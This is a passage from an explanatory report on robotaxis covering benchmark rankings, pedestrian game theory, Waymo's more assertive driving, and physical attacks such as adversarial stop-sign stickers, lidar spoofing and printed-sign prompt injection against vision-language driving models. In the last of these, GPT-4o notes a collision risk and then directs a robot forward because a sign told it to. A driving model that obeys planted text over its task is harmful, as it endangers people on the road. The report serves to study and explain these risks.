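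There is also evidence that NAVSIM's ranking of models predicts their closed-loop ranking. Wang and colleagues compared the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores of eight models and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Distance error had a far weaker correlation. A team that can't run closed-loop tests on every idea could sensibly use NAVSIM to discard the bad ones.

It is less useful for choosing among the good models. Three of the eight models were weak on both tests, and they account for much of the agreement. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6, which with five models could easily be due to chance. One of them, SafeDrive, had the best safety scores of all eight on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive, where it lost points for driving too slowly. The tests give different weight to caution, so neither is simply wrong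 about SafeDrive, and a city might weight caution differently from both.

Rankings also change between simulators. The model WA-JEPA completed 68 percent of turns in HUGSIM, more than any other model, but only 9 percent in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues noticed that models tend to do best on benchmarks their developers had used for training or testing. The five models with such a benchmark, including one that Gao and colleagues trained, completed 64 percent of the turns on it and 36 percent elsewhere. When, in one simulator, they replaced the program that converts planned paths into steering, their own model completed half as many turns. These effects are much larger than a difference of a point or two on a leaderboard.

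These failures make a weaker case against robotaxis. The models in Fail2Drive and BridgeSim come mostly from research groups, which train on public data and publish the results. A commercial service adds far more data, several kinds of sensor, separate safety checks and people who can help remotely, so a research model driving into a picture of a road is no evidence that a Waymo car would.

Even if that reply is right, a rising benchmark score doesn't show that a model is getting better at handling the unexpected. NavSafe-∞ tests that ability in photorealistic closed-loop simulation, with 280 scenarios in 28 categories, according to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026). Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned models succeeded in 62 percent of its cases, while a rule-based planner succeeded in 81 percent. Improvements in open-loop scores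 did not reliably lead to improvements on NavSafe-∞.

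## How do people behave around a car that always gives way?

Recorded traffic can't show how people treat a driverless car once they know how it behaves. Someone in a hurry who has watched driverless taxis stop for pedestrians all year may well step out in front of the next one, expecting it to stop.

### A game of chicken at the kerb

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse this behaviour as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car's passengers both want to go first, but both would rather wait than collide. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary of the work, observes that pedestrians on most streets give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver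 might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

Suppose the woman at the crossing gains $b$ if she walks and the car stops, loses $c$ if it hits her, and gains nothing by waiting. If she thinks the car will fail to stop with probability $q$, walking is worth $(1-q)\,b - q\,c$ to her on average. That is positive when

$$q < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

Suppose that crossing now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that she would give up 10 million seconds, or about four months, to avoid being hit. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below about one in a million. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 such encounters, she should wait for them. With the same preferences, she should cross in front of a driverless car if she believes it fails to stop less than once in a million encounters.

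She can't learn from experience alone that the chance is so low. By the rule of three, watching 100 cars stop shows only that $q$ is probably below 3 percent. But she can test the car by putting one foot on the road while it is still 45 metres away, then stepping back if it doesn't slow down. If she has to step back, she loses perhaps 2 seconds instead of 10 million, so the test is worthwhile as long as $q$ is below 10/12, or 83 percent. Millard-Ball makes a similar point, that pedestrians may only need to step into the street to make a risk-averse car slow down.

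The argument applies only where the car has room to brake. At 50 km/h, a car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres to stop, so no software can stop it in time if somebody steps out 10 metres ahead. Where cars have room to brake, Millard-Ball expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane more often and driverless cars to cut in front of one another.

### Keeping a small risk of collision

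The simple game treats the encounter as a single decision, but real pedestrians and drivers adjust as they approach each other. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled the encounter as a series of decisions, in a game they call Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian move towards the same spot in steps, and at each step both choose simultaneously whether to go fast or slow. Slowing down loses time, but a collision is much worse.

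A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose giving way costs one second and a collision costs each side $C$ seconds. If exactly one side gives way, the other passes first and the game ends. If both do the same thing, they are one step closer and choose again, and if the last step leaves the matter undecided, they collide. Let $v$ be the expected cost of remaining undecided after the current step, and $p$ the probability that the other side gives way now. In equilibrium, keeping going and giving way must have the same expected cost:

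$$(1-p)\,v = p\,v + (1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{v-1}{2v-1}$$

Both sides hold their course at a distance and become more likely to yield as they get closer. If a collision is counted as a loss of 100 seconds, working backwards from it gives each side a probability of yielding of under 1 percent nine steps before the last, 42 percent five steps before the last and almost 50 percent at the last step. The full model has the same pattern.

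The probability of yielding never reaches 100 percent, so some encounters end in a collision. If the two sides start far enough apart, the overall chance of a collision in this version is $1/(2C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of seconds of delay considered as bad as a collision. The chance is one in 199 if $C$ is 100, and about one in two million if $C$ is a million. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal of intent, the best strategy for both sides must include some chance of a collision. Human drivers already pose that risk through inattention, but a company would have to program it into its cars. At one in two million, a fleet with 100 million contested crossings a year would hit about 50 people a year as a result of its design.

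In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) call deliberate collisions unethical and warn that the law might treat a death caused this way as premeditated. They also discuss milder penalties, such as horns, jets of water, and driving close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable. These work in their equations too, but the milder the penalty, the more often the car must use it. If a close pass feels as bad to a pedestrian as losing 20 seconds, and crossing first saves her 10, the car has to keep going in a third of encounters before she prefers to wait. Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether the law allows deliberately inflicting even small penalties on the public.

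### Getting stuck among people who would make room

A cautious machine can stop moving even when nobody is taking advantage of it. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids them all, but its predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of about 55 square metres after three seconds. A few such circles cover a small plaza, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops or makes a long detour.

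Better predictions of each person's path don't solve this. In his doctoral thesis, Trautman gives the example of people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even with perfect predictions of their paths, the robot would find no gap. A human would keep walking, and the group would part. The planner fails because it treats other people's paths as fixed, but people in a crowd continually make room for each other.

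Trautman and Krause therefore predicted all the paths together. If $f_R$ is the robot's path, $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the other people's paths, and $z$ stands for the observations so far, their model has the form

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R \mid z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z)$$

The terms after $\psi$ give the probability of each path by itself. The factor $\psi$ makes a combination of paths less likely if any two come too close at the same moment. In the most likely combination, everybody bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own path from that combination.

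In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 completed runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one, which did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. At first, diners in denser crowds hardly noticed the robot, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a head with a sun hat. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved.

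The diners had a reason to step aside because the robot kept coming. They would have had less reason if they had learned that it always stopped. A car that relies on people to make room therefore needs them to expect that it might not stop, and they lose that expectation if it always gives way.

### Planning for how people will respond

Cars can use the same principle. Interaction-aware planning means choosing a path while taking into account how other people will respond to it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modelled the human driver as somebody who picks the best response to the car's plan. They inferred what drivers value, such as speed and distance from other cars, from examples of human driving. The car then solves

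$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(x,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

where $x$ is the current situation, $u_R$ is the car's plan, $u_H^*$ is the driver's best response to it, and $R_R$ is the value of the result for the car. Nobody programmed any signals, yet the calculation produced some. At an intersection, for example, the car backed up slightly to get a human driver to go first.

The equation assumes that the car leads and the human follows. If the human driver also expects to lead, both will go, and the result is chicken again. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, avoided this assumption by having both sides adjust to each other until neither would gain by changing. They also allowed drivers to differ in how much they care about others. An angle $\varphi$ describes this, and the driver maximises

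$$\cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

Here $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the rewards to the driver and to the other party. If the ego vehicle wants to turn left across an oncoming car, the oncoming driver might lose 2 seconds by braking and save the ego vehicle 6. A purely selfish driver ($\varphi = 0$) wouldn't brake, but one who weighs both rewards equally ($\varphi = 45$ degrees) would. The driver brakes when $\varphi$ is above about 18 degrees, so the ego vehicle needs only a rough estimate of $\varphi$ from the other car's motion.

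Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges on a California highway. Compared with a model that ignored interaction, treating every driver as a selfish player reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5 percent. Choosing the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18 percent, and continually updating the angle reduced it by 25 percent. In one merge, a driver's estimated angle shifted from selfish to considerate and back within seconds as the driver opened a gap and then closed it. The angle therefore describes a driver's current behavior as much as any lasting trait.

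The car that used these predictions was tested only in simulation. The highway recordings show only how people treat human drivers, and the plan is sensitive to errors in predicting how they would treat a driverless car. Suppose nosing into a lane saves the car 5 seconds if the driver behind makes room, but loses it 10 seconds if the driver doesn't and the car has to back off. If 80 percent of drivers make room, the manoeuvre saves 2 seconds on average. If only 60 percent do, it loses 1 second. Each time the car backs off, it gives drivers more reason to hold their position next time. In user studies, people responded as intended to robots designed to influence them in the first few encounters, then learned to avoid or ignore the robots.

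Defending a gap can also be dangerous. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a system designed to stop other drivers from cutting in but give way to aggressive ones. When an aggressive driver cut in with a gap of 30 metres, the system was less safe than ordinary adaptive cruise control because its attempt to overtake was riskier at that distance.

### Retraining on people's reactions

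Ordinary distribution shift is easier to deal with than changes in how people react to the car, because updating the software doesn't change the conditions it has to handle. Engineers who record driving in snow this winter can use the recordings next winter, even if the software has changed. Recordings of people's reactions go out of date when the software changes. If a car has always stopped for people and the company makes it more assertive, the existing logs contain no reactions to the new style, even if they cover 100 million miles.

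Performative prediction describes this feedback, and retraining can settle, as it did with the biased coin. Suppose 10 percent of pedestrians step out in front of ordinary traffic, and engineers train a car to slow in advance at 10 percent of crossings. People notice, and the share who step out rises to 10 percent plus half the share of crossings at which the car slows. Each round of retraining sets the car to slow at the latest share, and both shares settle at 20 percent. The car's predictions are now right, but without anyone having chosen it, the car slows twice as often as the original data suggested.

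Merging can work the other way. Suppose a model predicts what share of drivers will make room. When it predicts a higher share, the car pushes into smaller gaps and fewer drivers make room. If the real share is 125 percent minus 1.5 times the prediction, within the limits of 0 and 100 percent, then a prediction of 50 percent would be correct. But a model that starts at 60 percent and is repeatedly retrained on the real share would never reach 50.

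| Round of retraining | Crossing: share of approaches at which the car slows | Merging: predicted share who make room | Merging, averaging old prediction and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 15% | 35% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 16.3% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 19.4% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 19.8% | 100% | 50.0% |

In the third column, the software ends up alternating between predicting that everybody will make room and predicting that nobody will. In a linear example like this, retraining settles only if a change of one point in the prediction changes people's behaviour by less than one point. Averaging each new result with the old prediction weakens the reaction enough to stop the alternation here, but it also makes the car slower to adapt to changes unrelated to its own driving.

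These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. A company could give half its cars in a city a more assertive driving style and compare how people respond. This would show how people react to a car's movements in the moment, but not how reputation affects them, because the cars look alike and pedestrians would form one opinion of them all. To measure the effect of reputation, the company would have to use different styles in different cities and wait for people to learn how the cars in their city behave.

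### What people have done so far

The evidence that people exploit cautious cars is suggestive but limited. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle programmed to play Sequential Chicken. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to slow down by placing a foot on every floor tile. A passenger could cut the power at any time.

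People became more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the model fitted their behaviour best when a collision was treated as only as bad as a 3-second delay; one would expect millions of seconds. This figure probably reflects the experiment more than people's fear of cars, because the vehicle was too slow to do much harm and the model also treats a near miss as a collision. Camara and Fox report a similar 3 seconds for pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory, but a nearly infinite figure when participants faced a car in virtual reality. Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested crossings, but the experimenters kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close, so this percentage doesn't measure how much people exploit the vehicle.

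The passenger had to make three emergency stops. All the participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are few, but in each, people took more risks because they trusted somebody to stop the vehicle, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises three field studies in which drivers followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Wen and colleagues found this in Waymo's recordings, and Rahmati and colleagues found it with a test vehicle. In an experiment by Soni and colleagues, drivers also accepted smaller gaps in front of the automated car, and the team attributed both behaviours to drivers exploiting its defensive driving. Following closely is weak evidence of exploitation, though,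 because a driver gains little by it and may simply feel safe behind a car that brakes smoothly. Cutting in would be better evidence, but these studies did not directly measure the gaps drivers leave when they cut in.

Not everyone takes advantage of a car that gives way. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), all the participants who noticed that the automated cars drove differently responded to them. About half sped up and merged ahead of the automated cars, while the rest kept a larger distance. Several found those cars aggressive, so the participants were reacting more to unclear intentions than to politeness.

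As evidence about pedestrians on real streets, Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video analysis. Both suggest that people may take advantage of a vehicle once they understand that it always yields. But a questionnaire records only what people say they would do. The theory also predicts that people will take more liberties after a year than in the first week, a change that neither a short experiment nor a single set of recordings can detect.

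The evidence for the caution itself is better. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation. The system over-reacted to vehicles cutting in ahead of it in 81 percent of cases. At crosswalks, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian or cyclist had crossed in 71 percent of cases. A driver who cut in front of such a car would usually get plenty of room.

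### Waymo becomes more assertive

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report from December, describes how Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to wait at stop signs and let almost everybody in. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

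Exploitation may be only a small part of the reason. Ludwick gave the example of a stopped delivery truck, which a human driver would pass even by crossing a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now do the same. One regular passenger recalled waiting several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Hesitation can also be unsafe. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving automated cars. In 57 percent of them, a human driver hit the automated car from behind, often after it did something the driver hadn't expected.

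Some pedestrians noticed the change. A man told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Bindley also describes a car that moved off out of turn at a four-way stop and then changed lanes without signalling, and another that made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers. At the time, Californian police couldn't ticket a driverless car, though the law was about to change. Waymo told Bindley that its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, which sometimes conflict.

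It is hard to say which later problems, if any, came from the new style. MotorBiscuit mentions a federal investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, including 19 violations that schools in Austin reported. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo that looked for a way round patrol cars holding back traffic on a Californian freeway in November 2026. Both cases look like impatience, but a car with the old software could have done the same if it failed to understand the bus's stop sign or the police manoeuvre.

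Waymo's average safety record was good when the change became public. Bindley quotes the company's figure of 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. By June 2026, after 270 million driverless miles, Waymo estimated that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury. These figures combine miles from before and after the change, so they don't isolate its effect. They also don't show whether the new driving style deterred people from cutting in or stepping out. To find out, Waymo would need to compare how often people did this on the same streets before and after the change.

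### Reasons to keep waiting

Millard-Ball's argument assumes that people can recognise a driverless car. The Drive reports that he acknowledged they might not be able to during a slow rollout, and might wait to be sure the car had seen them. A few human drivers would be enough to keep them waiting. If 1 percent of cars have human drivers who fail to stop once in 1,000 encounters, and all the cars look the same, the chance that any given car fails to stop is at least one in 100,000, which is still ten times the woman's threshold. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise, so this gives them little protection.

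Even then, she may doubt that this car has seen her, especially at night or when she steps out from behind a parked van. At a pedestrian's threshold of one in a million, even slight doubt could stop her from crossing. She can avoid much of the danger by first testing the car with one foot on the road. Doubt should therefore discourage people more from walking straight out than from making the car slow down.

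Many people also don't want to hold up others. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of participants took other people's interests into account and about 40 percent considered only their own. People may not extend that consideration to an empty taxi. Customs also differ between cities. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through traffic while tourists hesitate and dash, because only residents know how the drivers will behave. Customs can therefore restrain people, but people can also learn through them that a certain kind of car always stops.

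Millard-Ball suggests that cities might respond by putting fences along pavements, removing crosswalks and fining more jaywalkers. Driverless cars carry cameras, so they could record a driver who repeatedly forces them to brake. But these measures would not affect pedestrians who have the right of way and are no longer afraid to use it. Millard-Ball sees a possible benefit in that, since cities could choose to give more street space to pedestrians.

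The harm to traffic depends heavily on how many people cross. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and always step out, and the car needs a clear gap of 6 seconds to get through. The average delay is 0.3 seconds with one pedestrian a minute, about 4 seconds with one every 6 seconds, about 32 seconds with one every 2 seconds, and more than six and a half minutes with one every second. A car could therefore give way to everybody on most streets and lose almost no time, but it would hardly move outside a busy station.

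People who get used to cautious cars may also step out in front of cars driven by humans. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which inconsistent behaviour between automated and human-driven cars could cause more crashes during the transition to automated driving. A pedestrian might mistake a human-driven car for a driverless one and step out while its driver is looking at a phone.

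## What happens when people try to deceive or obstruct the car?

Unlike pedestrians who take advantage of a cautious car just to cross the road, some people want the car to fail, whether to cause a crash, make a political point or amuse their friends. They can try to deceive the perception model, the sensors or a model that reads text, or they can disrupt the whole taxi service. Researchers have demonstrated many of the deceptions, but members of the public have mostly just obstructed the cars.

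### Altered signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern an algorithm had chosen to make a classifier label it a speed limit sign. The classifier did so in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving vehicle. Altered signs are the most studied case, but a projected image or a printed picture could also deceive a driving system, as Fail2Drive's walls did in simulation.

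Such a pattern has to work at many sizes, because the sign grows in the picture as the car approaches. A car at 50 km/h takes about 3 seconds to go from 50 metres away to 10. A camera running at 20 frames a second takes nearly 60 pictures in that time, and the sign is five times as wide in the last as in the first. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested earlier altered images and found that a car would misread a sign only from a small range of distances. They wrote that these attacks might become "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless somebody found patterns that worked under most viewing conditions.

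The stickers partly met that challenge, since they worked from a moving vehicle. But they had fooled a classifier, which only has to name a sign in a picture of that sign. A car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene. The sceptics replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By December, three of them, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had built patterns that fooled two standard detectors, though they had to alter the images heavily (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign reader.

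### Do the attacks work on cars people can buy?

Testing one car reveals little about cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The four cars were among five listed models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), and the team agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belongs to which car.

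The manufacturers keep their software secret, so the team designed sign alterations using public models and tested whether they also stopped the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The team tried 30 combinations of three published methods, two public models and five pairings of car and sign. Of these, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, both against stop-sign detection in the same car. The success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the methods.

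Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. To plant a fake sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the alteration works at each with probability $f$, the chances are

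$$P(\text{hide}) = f^{\,m} \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

If a car checks for a sign at five moments during an approach, and an alteration has an independent 50 percent chance of fooling it each time, an attacker can hide a real sign on only about 3 percent of approaches, because the alteration must work all five times. The attacker can make the car detect a fake sign on about 97 percent of approaches, because the alteration needs to work only once.

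When the team applied this reasoning to measurements of the sticker method on a model whose workings the attacker knew, the success rate fell from 56.8 percent of frames to 6.6 percent of approaches. For another method, tested on models the attacker didn't know, the team estimated success rates of 12 percent for hiding a stop sign and 64 percent for faking one. Sign memory therefore protects a car from running a stop sign that somebody has altered, but makes the car more likely to brake for one that doesn't exist.

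Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that failed had it. The formula also treats successive moments as independent, but a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. So in practice hiding should be somewhat easier than the formula predicts, and faking somewhat harder. The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright sun, and measured what the driver's display showed, so they are weak evidence of how a robotaxi would have driven.

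Patterns in the scene can change the path an end-to-end model plans, even though the model may have no separate sign reader to deceive. *Off the Rails* (2026) added a simulated patch to NAVSIM scenes, which raised the share of DiffusionDrive's plans coming dangerously close to a collision to 22.8 percent, from 4.9 percent. The main danger was hitting something straight ahead, and the altered plans never left the road or went the wrong way. A model trained on artificially varied images resisted the patch better but remained highly vulnerable to changes made directly to the image data. NAVSIM scores a single plan, so none of the models could correct its plan half a second later, when the patch would have looked different.

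### False lidar returns

An attacker's laser can overwrite the reflections that a lidar relies on, making real objects vanish or phantom ones appear. In most earlier experiments the sensor stood still, and in the rest the car moved at no more than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid objects from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. The attack succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance they give for that speed, so a car that first detects an obstacle at that point has no time left to react.

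Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, and some also mark the pulses to recognise their own reflections. The team got round the marking too, with a method that worked until the car was 40 metres away. More elaborate marking would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range.

In a final test, a car running the open-source system Autoware failed to detect a dummy car and drove into it. Sato and colleagues ran this test at night, at 5 km/h, on a private road they had closed to everyone else. The attack, on a straight, flat road, needed purpose-built equipment to find a small sensor at a distance and keep aiming at it. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that cheap reflective surfaces, without any electronics, can also make Autoware detect objects that aren't there or miss ones that are.

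*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, explains that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the deception lasts, the object is close, and the software trusts the lidar over the other sensors. If the cameras or radar still detect the object and the software gives them enough weight, the car brakes anyway. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison as a defence. After misleading a lidar system about its own position, they could detect the attack by checking the system's estimate against motion sensors, which a laser doesn't affect.

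### Text that gives orders

Models that handle both images and language, such as the one in Waymo's system, can read text in a scene, so anyone can try to influence them with a printed sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to make such models issue a driving command chosen by the attacker. They tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, on street scenes from DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers questions about the scene and what the car should do. They also tested printed signs on a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle in front of it.

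| Model | Test | Attacker's command without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | new street scenes | 2% | 82% |
| InternVL | new street scenes | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | robot car, sign at the side | 4% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | robot car, sign on the obstacle | 17% | 54% |
| InternVL | robot car, sign at the side | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's command without any sign, so the signs account for only about 18 of its 51 points on street scenes. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to misdirect because it reads better. In one test, GPT-4o noted that the robot could collide with something if it moved forward, then told the robot to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

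Simple signs sometimes failed, and the team relied on testing many versions on the same models beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes that requirement and still reports success rates above 80 percent on a ground vehicle with a camera. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites an average accuracy drop of 26 percentage points across 99 models when misleading text is in view. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) reports that text in the image was still effective in a competition to attack driving models. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average success rate of 54 percent for wordless patterns on a vehicle's surface.

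Engineers can't protect a car from misleading text by training it to ignore all text, because some of it is binding. In one example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model instructed to drive ahead followed the text on a billboard and turned right instead. In another, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The model handled both cases correctly when the researchers added a step that judged whether each piece of text was relevant. These are two selected examples with edited photographs, so they don't show how often the step works. The step would also help little against a convincing fake of an official sign, which most human drivers would obey too.

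These success rates measure how often a model's answer changed, not how often a commercial car would crash. In a commercial car, other components track pedestrians, and a separate layer may reject a dangerous path.

### Cones, eggs and fifty taxis

People who object to robotaxis have used simpler methods. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Waymo and Cruise cars caused 12 reported incidents involving San Francisco's public transport, such as blocking a bus in a narrow street, according to Fortune (2023). Futurism's *End of the Road* describes how the activist group Safe Street Rebel responded with a "Week of the Cone", in which members placed traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. The cars stopped because their software treats a cone as an obstacle.

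People can still stop driverless cars with traffic cones. Since Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, a man in a Toyota Corolla has repeatedly stopped its cars, boxed them in with cones and thrown eggs at them. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) notes that his car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing firm. Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, but it was looking for another legal way to stop him.

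Some attacks are more serious. Tangermann recalls rioters setting Waymos on fire and vandals slashing their tyres. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports vandalism that left a passenger helpless inside the car. A taxi driver might have found a way to drive off, but a robotaxi stays where it is when people stand round it. A company can't easily change that, because a car that pushes through a hostile crowd might also push through a friendly one.

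*A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) describes a prank by Riley Walz that targeted the service instead of individual cars. Fifty people gathered on a dead-end street and ordered a Waymo at the same moment. The cars backed up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. SFist (2025) dates the prank to July 2025 and reports that nobody got in, so each participant paid a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in total.

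Walz called it a denial-of-service attack, the term for flooding a website with so many requests that it stops working. Hong points out that California already required companies to follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. But the participants used the app exactly as customers do, without breaking into any system.

Waymo has since produced a similar jam by itself. Up to 50 of its empty cars drove into a dead-end street in Atlanta in one hour, according to Gadget Review's *Empty Waymo Robotaxis Swarm Atlanta Neighborhood, Circle Cul-De-Sac For Hours*. Residents who wanted only to keep traffic away from their children blocked the entrance with a children's sign, and eight cars got stuck.

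### Why crude tactics are commoner

A traffic cone can obstruct a self-driving car because the car should stop for cones. This tactic works on nearly every attempt and requires no knowledge of the software, whereas an attacker who alters a sign has to find a mistake that the particular car makes. Obstruction is also hard to prevent, because making a car better at stopping for anything doubtful makes it easier to obstruct. Engineers can retrain a model that misreads a stickered sign, but a car that ignored cones would drive into roadworks.

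People also have more reason to obstruct a robotaxi than to deceive it into crashing. A protester wants people to see a stranded robotaxi, and a prankster wants a good story. Either would gain very little from causing a crash and could face a long prison sentence. Someone who wants to hurt people on the road has easier ways than deceiving a lidar, including ways that work on human drivers.

The risk of being caught depends on whether the person is inside the car or on the street. Waymo can identify its riders, and Prada (2026), in *Waymo Snitched on Teens for Drinking and Shooting Toy Guns*, describes a ride that ended with police waiting for two 15-year-olds. The cars' cameras offer less protection against people on the street. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, wrote in December 2026 that after about 30 incidents, police were still unsure whether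 they could charge the Denver man with a crime.

Researchers staged all the technical attacks described here, from the stickers to the printed commands. The attacks on public roads were physical obstruction, vandalism and mass summoning. That is reassuring, but a successful deception might leave few traces. If a car braked for a fake sign that somebody then removed, an investigator could easily blame an ordinary perception error. Technical attacks may also become easier. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which makes software for cars, told Hong that AI already helps people find and exploit weaknesses in connected vehicles much faster.

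### One weakness in every car

Human drivers can be tricked too, by a stolen stop sign, a false diversion or someone waving them into a dead end. But different people notice different things, whereas every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a trick that fools one car may fool the rest.

If 1,000 human drivers pass an altered sign and each has a 5 percent chance of misreading it, about 50 will misread it. Now suppose 1,000 identical driverless cars pass the sign, and there is a 5 percent chance that the alteration works on their software. The average is still 50 cars, but either all of them misread the sign or none do. An attacker can therefore try different alterations on one car and use any that works on the other 999. If the attacker tries 20, each with an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent. An attacker who tested one human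 driver would learn much less about how to fool the others.

Real cars aren't quite identical in this sense, because they approach from different angles and in different light. Even so, Wang and colleagues' two successful alterations worked in every run. Neither worked on the other car that could read stop signs, so a city with cars from several companies is less exposed than a city with cars from only one.

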